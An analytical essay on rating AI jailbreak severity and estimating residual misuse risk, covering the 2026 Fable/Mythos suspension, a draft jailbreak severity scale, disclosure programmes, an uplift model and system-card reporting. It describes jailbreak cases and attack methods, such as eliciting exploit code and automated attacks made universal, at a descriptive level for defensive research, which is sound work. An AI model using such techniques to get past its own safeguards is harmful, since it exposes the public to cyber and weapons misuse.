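In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took a leading model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

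Amazon called administration officials about its findings on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies raised concerns that night or the next morning, Axios reported. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 that afternoon, the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

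Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Axios's sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. One source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic "overly confident" and said the company should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending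 their own software.

Anthropic then tested its claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder tasks that the researchers didn't try. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

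The government and Anthropic also seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak had actually produced, while the government may have been judging the power of the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If the model's power is the concern, any gap in its safeguards is alarming, even if the first output to get through is harmless.

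Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more routine coding and debugging.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Without an agreed measure of severity, developers could not tell which findings to fix first, and governments could not tell when to act. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyber defenders access to Mythos. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

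Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
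| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many false leads scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

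If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores and convert the total to a level. They can then raise that level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if the developer can't fix the flaw soon, or if combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes them all more dangerous.

Danger depends on the factors in combination, and adding the scores can reflect this. If each point stands for a fixed multiple of danger, adding points amounts to multiplying the factors. For example, if one point means three times the danger, two points mean nine times. Anthropic calls its scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so the totals don't support such exact comparisons.

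Adding the scores can also give very different jailbreaks the same total. Suppose one scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, while another scores 1 on all four axes. Both total 4 and start at the same level, although the first gives expert-level help with a single target and the second gives slight help with several. The option to raise a level exists partly for cases like the first. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that reveals a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which may deserve an urgent response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

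### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when the example assumes that no other tool could. These cases receive more serious ratings than a third, in which someone uses a jailbroken present-day model to find the same flaw. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the third jailbreak provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0.

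By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right. The scale therefore adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute, that severity depends on how much help an attacker gains rather than on how powerful the model is. I think that is the right test for a single answer, but it makes the rating depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

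The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question.

Severity is hard to rate partly because the least protected capable model sets the baseline for all the others. If an open-weight model will write a certain exploit for anyone, a jailbreak that gets the same exploit from Fable 5 gives an attacker nothing new. Also, if each new model is only slightly better than the last, a jailbreak of each one may score low, even though attackers end up with far more help than they had a year earlier.

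### The Frontier Model Forum's version and CVSS

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment in its headline. These match the first three of Anthropic's axes, but the Forum's system may include others. The clearest change is in who backs the proposal. Anthropic had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners, but not OpenAI, which belongs to the Forum.

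Both proposals follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS groups these scores into five bands, from none (0) to critical (9.0 to 10.0), and many companies tie their repair deadlines to the bands, according to CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*.

CVSS has no close equivalent of capability gain. A jailbreak matters less if another model gives the same help freely, but a flaw in one company's server is just as serious when other companies' servers have flaws too. The two systems also treat new evidence differently. Under FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a flaw's score falls if nobody has exploited it and no exploit code or instructions are public. Anthropic's draft covers some of this through discoverability, but assessors can't lower a level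 once they have added up the scores.

CVSS also draws on more expert judgement than CJS does. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of version 4.0 sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them. The designers used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe, then assigned scores. A similar exercise for CJS would show whether experts consider jailbreaks with equal totals equally dangerous.

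Despite that work, CVSS has often misled people about what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, cites research finding that prioritising flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision procedure based on factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The attack data behind EPSS has no public equivalent for jailbreaks, because usually only the developer can see who is using one.

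Other scoring systems already compete with CJS. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a technique that works on more models and more companies' products. None of Anthropic's axes directly measures this breadth. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the OWASP project, warns that practitioners may have to translate between incompatible scales.

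### Context, self-grading and biology

Resilient Cyber argues that severity depends on where a company has deployed the model. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls the company's servers. Organisations could adjust the published score for their own systems, but Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, because few adjusted CVSS scores.

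This objection is strongest when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. When users jailbreak a model to get help with their own attacks, they can use the answers anywhere, so the setting matters less. In that case, a score for the technique is a sensible starting point, though it still needs to specify the model and access tier.

A harder problem is that developers rate the severity of flaws in their own safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has found that companies listen to its reports but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to fix them. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because the developer can still give low scores on the axes.

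A published scale makes such choices easier to challenge. If a developer claims that weaker models can do the same thing, others can test those models, but they need to see the jailbreak first, and a developer can't safely publish one that still works. A trusted outsider could review it instead, a role Moussouris briefly held in June, though Anthropic chose her. People who report jailbreaks may also be biased, particularly if a higher severity rating brings a larger reward.

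The CJS axes may also fit biology badly. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to output that matches or accelerates experts, but one of the main fears about biological weapons is that a model will help people with only basic training. A technique that works for a single pathogen looks narrow on the breadth axis, yet one complete route to a weapon could be enough for a catastrophe. Assessors can often test an exploit safely on an isolated computer, but they can't test instructions for a weapon by making the weapon.

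Despite these problems, evaluators could still ask the same four questions about a biological jailbreak, since it matters what the jailbreak adds, how many steps it covers, and how easily people can find and use it. But they would have to change the scoring rules, perhaps by rating help to novices separately and measuring breadth as the share of necessary steps covered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the cyber scale and want developers to agree on similar ones for other catastrophic risks.

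### A system for reporting jailbreaks

A severity scale is of little use if the people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do so. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies require researchers to apply for a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies then grade the findings against a rubric that researchers can't see. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

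Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for Amazon's technique supports their view, although the fix came with more false alarms.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which opened after the June episode, is much less restrictive. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk.

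Under the proposal, every developer would accept reports on many kinds of harm all year and publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also alert governments and other affected developers. An independent expert would hear appeals against a developer's grading. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics.

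For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the reporting and repair of software flaws since 1988. It would vet the researchers who submit jailbreaks, grade their findings on a common scale and alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs before the researcher could publish. Developers would also fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would have a financial tie to the companies it graded, though a weaker one than a company's own staff have.

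Some channels for sharing and reporting jailbreaks already exist. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but developers can still choose whether to respond.

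The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks reported for each model, their severity and how long each took to fix. Severity grades would make those counts more useful, but a popular model with a generous bounty would probably still attract more reports than an equally weak one that few people attacked.

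## Estimating the risk that remains

Severity ratings help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. The developer also needs an estimate of residual risk to decide whether to release a model. Residual risk is the harm to expect with the safeguards in place, allowing for their known and suspected failures. Red-teaming provides only part of that estimate. A developer may learn that an expert needed seven hours to break a model, but still not know how many people want to misuse it or how much damage they would do.

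### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, rather than argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous.

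The case concerns novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It covers harmful projects on which a novice spends more than two weeks. (The paper calls these "misuse attempts", but a project may include hundreds of attempts at a jailbreak.)

First, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers every step towards the harm. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled over time. The developer combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the end of the test.

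Clymer and colleagues treat two of the safeguards, account bans and identity checks, separately. Bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer lets them continue and adds time to their scores instead. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks.

The other is patching, since the imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A novice can use only about three answers a day, because the rest of the project also takes time, so a patch may arrive before a new jailbreak has helped much. A red-teamer with the same jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

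The next stage is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which converts effort into harm:

expected annual harm = projects per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long people persist, since somebody who works for a year is more likely to succeed than somebody who gives up after a month. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant, then subtracts the harm that would happen if the assistant did not exist. The difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the harm without an assistant contains the wrong success curve, apparently a misprint.)

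Experts estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected one. The red-team results then stretch the second curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a novice has had answered, Q is the number an unprotected assistant would answer per day, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards. If 60 requests would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 30, a novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, p.

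### What happens when bypass effort doubles

Suppose 100 novices a year start a harmful project, at evenly spaced times, and each gives up after four months. A success does $1 billion of damage. Each month of work raises the chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without AI, and by 0.1 points with an unprotected assistant. The developer will accept an uplift of up to $100 million a year in expected damage.

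The projects add up to 400 months of work a year. Without AI, that work produces 0.08 successes on average (400 × 0.02%), or $80 million of expected harm. With an unprotected assistant, it produces 0.4 successes on average, or $400 million of expected harm.

If novices spend as long evading the safeguards as doing useful work, only half of the 400 months are productive. If they spend twice as long on evasion as on useful work, only a third are.

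| Assistant | Evasion time per month of useful work | Expected annual harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $80 million | – |
| Unprotected | None | $400 million | $320 million |
| Original safeguards | 1 month | $200 million | $120 million |
| Bypass effort doubled | 2 months | $133 million | $53 million |
| Doubled again | 4 months | $80 million | None |

Doubling the bypass effort cuts the uplift by more than half and brings the assistant under the threshold. A second doubling makes the assistant no more useful to a novice than having no AI. With even stronger safeguards, the formula would give a negative uplift, because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests however long each one takes. Real novices would presumably stop using the assistant, so zero is a sensible minimum.

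### A universal jailbreak halfway through the year

Now suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak six months after the release of the assistant whose safeguards take twice as much effort to bypass. Every novice starts using the jailbreak immediately, and the safeguards have no effect until the developer fixes the problem.

About 33 novices are at work at any time (100 × 4/12). During each month that the jailbreak works, each novice's chance of success rises by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.033. This adds about $22 million of expected harm per month.

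| Time until the fix | Uplift for the whole year |
|---|---|
| One week | $58 million |
| One month | $76 million |
| Two months | $98 million |
| Three months | $120 million |
| No fix that year | $187 million |

The developer has slightly more than two months to respond before the year's uplift exceeds $100 million. If news of the jailbreak also doubled the number of people attempting projects while it lasted, the total would reach about $109 million even if the developer fixed it within a month. Clymer and colleagues assume in their own simulation that a jailbreak does not attract more people.

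The deadline also depends on how the developer applies the threshold. Clymer and colleagues track the annual rate of harm at each moment instead of the total for the year. Novices who finish one month after the jailbreak have had a month of unprotected help, and their projects add harm at a rate of $120 million a year. The rate exceeds the $100 million threshold after three weeks, so a one-month response would pass a test based on the yearly total but fail one based on the rate.

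In the simulation, the rate took three months to reach the threshold, which left ample time for the hypothetical developer to respond within the promised month. Both figures come from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary. A one-month response works here because novices need months to finish a project. It would be far too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

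### The weakest inputs

The number of projects and the damage per success are probably the hardest inputs to estimate. The estimated uplift is proportional to each, so if either is ten times too low, the uplift will be too. In the example with doubled bypass effort, the verdict would change if either figure were 1.9 times as high.

There is little data on how many people try to cause mass casualties or how much damage they do on average. Few people try, and many of those who do are never identified. The average damage may depend mostly on a very rare outcome, such as a pandemic, that no known attempt has caused.

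Errors in the estimated bypass effort have a more limited effect, because the uplift can only range from zero, if the safeguards remove it entirely, to $320 million, if they do nothing. That range is still wide enough for the verdict to be either safe or unsafe.

Red-teaming measures how much time experts lose to the safeguards, but the risk model's input is the time novices would lose. Clymer and colleagues use the expert times unchanged, arguing that this will overstate the risk because red-teamers are more skilled than novices. In the example, if experts lose two months to the safeguards for each month of useful work and novices lose four, the true uplift is zero rather than $53 million.

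This argument fails if novices can copy a published jailbreak instead of finding their own. Clymer and colleagues respond by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets throughout the deployment. The developer also offers its own bounty, and buys jailbreaks if their price falls to what a novice could afford. That seems necessary, since the test would otherwise measure how hard it is to invent a jailbreak rather than how hard it is to get one.

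UK AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is close to the fivefold difference in the example, but someone who writes a feasible protocol may still fail in the laboratory.

The rest of the safety case also relies heavily on judgement. Clymer and colleagues list only "Expert assessment" as evidence for the choice of requests, the model's assumptions and its parameters. They admit that some of the assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. But conservative choices compound, and doubling five inputs that multiply together makes the estimate 32 times as high. A company could then withdraw a useful product because of caution alone, which Clymer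 and colleagues call "crying wolf".

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers events up to 15 July. The report's misuse sections deal with chemical and biological weapons, which it divides into novel and existing weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from each category as low, with "substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons, according to a news story on Webull, a trading platform. Cyberattacks are not among the report's core threats, so it gives them no separate risk rating, although Fable's cyber safeguards were tested extensively.

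Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so a verdict of "low" risk depends partly on the safeguards and partly on how few people are likely to try to misuse the model. The blogger thezvi (2026) covers both in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic estimated that any given group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a novel weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of succeeding, and that the resulting weapon has a 5% to 20% chance per decade of being used. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. thezvi reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

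The top of this range is 400 times the bottom, and thezvi considers even the top too low. Thezvi thinks the estimate for accidental or deliberate use looks especially low, and argues that large nations would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. The probability of an attempt would then depend on the probability of success, and better AI could raise both.

Anthropic's red-team evidence comes from its own staff, bounty participants and outside testers. Thezvi was most struck that UK AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a possible reason: the government teams built automated systems that kept improving an attack, and used one of them to make a weaker jailbreak universal. Anthropic plans to make its internal red team better at finding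 jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined, but had not done so by August. Until it does, the internal team's failure to find a jailbreak is not strong evidence that skilled outsiders would fail too.

The most serious doubt comes from conversations that were never screened, not from jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors giving feedback on its models. The system had labelled the traffic as internal use. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the classifiers, an average of about 2,700 each.

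Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

A red-team test of the classifiers could not have revealed either problem, because it measures how well they work when switched on. In the uplift model, the bypass effort for those contractors was zero. If 1% of the novices in the invented example had such access, the uplift would rise only from $53 million to $56 million. But the size of an undiscovered gap is unknown, and the contractor gap was still open when Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February. The August report changed the February verdict from "very low" to "low".

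Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic redacts some passages. Claude's review of the report suggests that one item was completely redacted, though that item concerns monitoring Anthropic's internal use of AI rather than misuse by customers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

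### Why results go out of date

A red-team result goes out of date when an input to the risk estimate changes. A patch raises the effort needed to bypass a safeguard, and a newly published attack lowers it. A developer may also loosen its filters because they block too many legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a jailbreak success rate of 4.4% for the first-generation classifiers, but that figure no longer describes the safeguards Anthropic uses.

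A more capable model can increase the risk even if its safeguards are just as hard to break. Suppose a new assistant in the invented example is twice as useful to novices, and evading its safeguards still takes two months for each month of useful work. The red-team results would be the same, but the uplift would rise from $53 million to $187 million.

Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, a month after the period it covered, and released Fable 5.1 in September. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a continuing process and recommend testing for as long as the model is available. A developer that can't keep testing could at least publish the conditions under which a test result no longer applies, such as a new model, a change to the filters or a public universal jailbreak.

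Bounties help by keeping outsiders searching after release. Monitoring adds evidence about real attackers, which a red team can't provide. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after conversations had ended, and paid outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. With one exception, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their safeguards may have deterred criminals, but the models had also been available for less time, and Mythos only to selected organisations. Monitoring also misses some misuse, so the number of cases found is a minimum. A company that detects half of all harmful projects should double its count before using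 it in a risk model, but companies usually have no reliable way to know what share they detect.

### The case for delay

Researchers at UK AISI, three of whom are among Clymer's co-authors, have helped develop the argument that safeguards are valuable even if skilled testers eventually break nearly every system, because they slow attackers down. UK AISI's finding that one model took 40 times as long to break as another supports this argument, since attackers can't spend that time on the rest of a harmful project. Some people will give up, and others will be slow enough for the developer to notice them or fix the weakness.

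Delay also gives everyone else time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them. In the uplift model, such measures reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage each successful attack causes, even if the safeguards later fail.

How long this lasts depends on other developers. UK AISI, citing external data, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can give the same help, attackers no longer need to jailbreak the closed one. In the invented example, the harm without the assistant would then rise from $80 million to $400 million, and the assistant's uplift would fall to zero. The developer would easily meet its threshold just when total risk was highest. This is a good reason to publish the total risk as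 well as the uplift, and Anthropic's August report considers both.

The argument from delay assumes that defenders use the extra time. It is fairly strong when they have a specific job to finish, such as patching known software flaws. It is weaker for biological threats if new vaccines or better detection would take years, since a delay of a few months would make little difference.

### Numbers or words

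A numerical estimate lets readers see which assumptions matter. A reader who expects 300 people a year to attempt misuse, rather than 100, can change the figure and check whether the conclusion still holds. A developer can also use the risk model to decide how quickly it must respond to a jailbreak, which it couldn't do with only a rating of "low".

Readers may mistake invented inputs for measurements. Clymer and colleagues call their example "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they believe an uncertain model is generally better than none. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found unresolved questions about nearly every part of the process, including how to structure the models, combine evidence and validate the results. They argue that progress will require independent evaluation and institutions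 that can keep the models up to date.

Verbal ratings avoid false precision and let assessors consider evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as the discovery that some filters had been switched off for eleven months. But it is hard to tell exactly what the ratings mean. Thezvi points out that no strict definition seems to separate "very low", "low" and "medium". Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 means expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The top of its range for novel weapons is an annual chance of about 0.2%, which would still mean at least tens of billions. Some of that risk would exist without Claude, but few readers would guess from the word "low" that the expected damage could be so large.

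A one-word rating also combines the size of a risk with uncertainty about it. Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. Readers can't tell from the new rating whether Anthropic's best estimate of the risk rose or Anthropic only became less certain of it.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking ratings. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems that automate research. It drew on evidence that ordinary readers don't have, including five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

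Developers could combine the two approaches by defining each word as a numerical range, as Clymer and colleagues propose. A company could then report that it considers a risk "low", state the range of annual harm that "low" covers, and give the highest and lowest estimates its experts thought plausible. If the estimates ran from well below the threshold to well above it, the company would have to explain why it released the model anyway.

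## What published test reports disclose

Outsiders can check a developer's estimate of the remaining risk only if they can see the test results behind it. Developers usually publish those results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's training, abilities and safety tests. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on documents from four companies, sensibly argues that these cards should let an outside reader trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to some account of the remaining risk.

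### The system cards of autumn 2026

The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states clearly that OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, and that the results measure only one layer of its defences.

OpenAI ran two kinds of test. The first used a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which automated attackers had written to break earlier OpenAI models. In the card, OpenAI gives the share of these attacks that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. In the second test, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers over several turns. For this test, OpenAI reports how often Astra withstood all of a given number of attacks, so one successful attack means Astra failed that set.

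The fixed prompts exaggerate Astra's improvement over older models because the attackers designed them to beat those models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps to show whether Astra learned to refuse more than familiar attacks, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

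In a separate account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The precision of this figure depends on the number of attempts. The 95% confidence interval for an 8.5% failure rate would be 5.4% to 13.2% with 200 attempts, and 7.4% to 9.8% with 2,000.

Readers can sometimes estimate the number of attempts from a confidence interval. A refusal rate of 95%, with an interval from 93% to 97%, implies roughly 456 independent attempts (0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96/0.02)²). This works only if the developer treated the attempts as independent when it calculated the interval.

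The card gives more detail about Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, which used 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 3.1%. The number of attempts therefore explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%, and differences in the attacks and scenarios probably explain the rest.

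OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) highlights OpenAI's admission that jailbreak resistance got worse in both new models and that the company adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but because the models changed during testing, readers need to know whether each result comes from before or after the adjustment.

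Anthropic publishes one card for both Fable and Mythos. The version 5.2 card, released in November, has a chapter on safeguards and another on the safety of agents, according to the contents that Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Responses in a Fable 5 session can also come from another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5's safeguards are triggered, which happens in less than 5% of sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A tester who gets a harmful answer may therefore have jailbroken Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, so a test report should record which model replied.

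Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists some results from automated safety tests, rather than human red-teaming, as increases or decreases compared with another model. This makes them harder to interpret, because a drop of two percentage points in a failure rate could mean a fall from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has sections on safeguards that run while the model answers, account enforcement, trusted access and independent external testing. A year and a half earlier, Bankston, an AI governance expert, had criticised the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card for leaving out details of red-teaming, Fortune reported. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Argon's safeguard results are a guide to Carbon only if the two models have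 similar safeguards.

The table lists examples of what the three developers have disclosed. A developer missing from a row may still have published something on the subject.

| Item | Examples from 2026 | What would make the result easier to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration tested | OpenAI: Astra without production safeguards for jailbreaks, and with safeguards for Gray Swan's test | Results for each product and access tier |
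| Number of attempts | OpenAI: 1,810 selected attacks in Gray Swan's test | The total number of attempts, with the unit |
| Number of failures | OpenAI: refusal rates with confidence intervals. Anthropic: no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 | Exact counts, including less severe failures |
| Attack types | OpenAI: fixed prompts and adaptive attackers | A list of the types that testers did not try |
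| Tester hours | Anthropic: more than 1,000 hours in a bounty for Fable 5 | The number of people and of separate campaigns |
| Grader error | OpenAI's jailbreak section describes the scoring but gives no error rate | Missed jailbreaks and false alarms for each model |
| Outside testers | OpenAI: Gray Swan. Anthropic: bounty participants. Google: a section on independent testing | Their access, time and right to publish |
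| Known unfixed jailbreaks | OpenAI: repeats old jailbreaks to check that Astra resists them | The number still open, with their severity and age |

Outside researchers can disclose more about their methods because they have less to protect. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in hundreds of thousands of attempts, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of five AI judges reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four judges agreed.

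Readers can use the stated rule to work out which errors to expect. Suppose each judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers and recognises 80% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. The panel would then wrongly confirm about 0.05% of the harmless answers but reject 26% of the real jailbreaks. It also can't recover any jailbreak that the first grader missed, because it reviews only apparent successes.

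### Kaur's review of nine earlier disclosures

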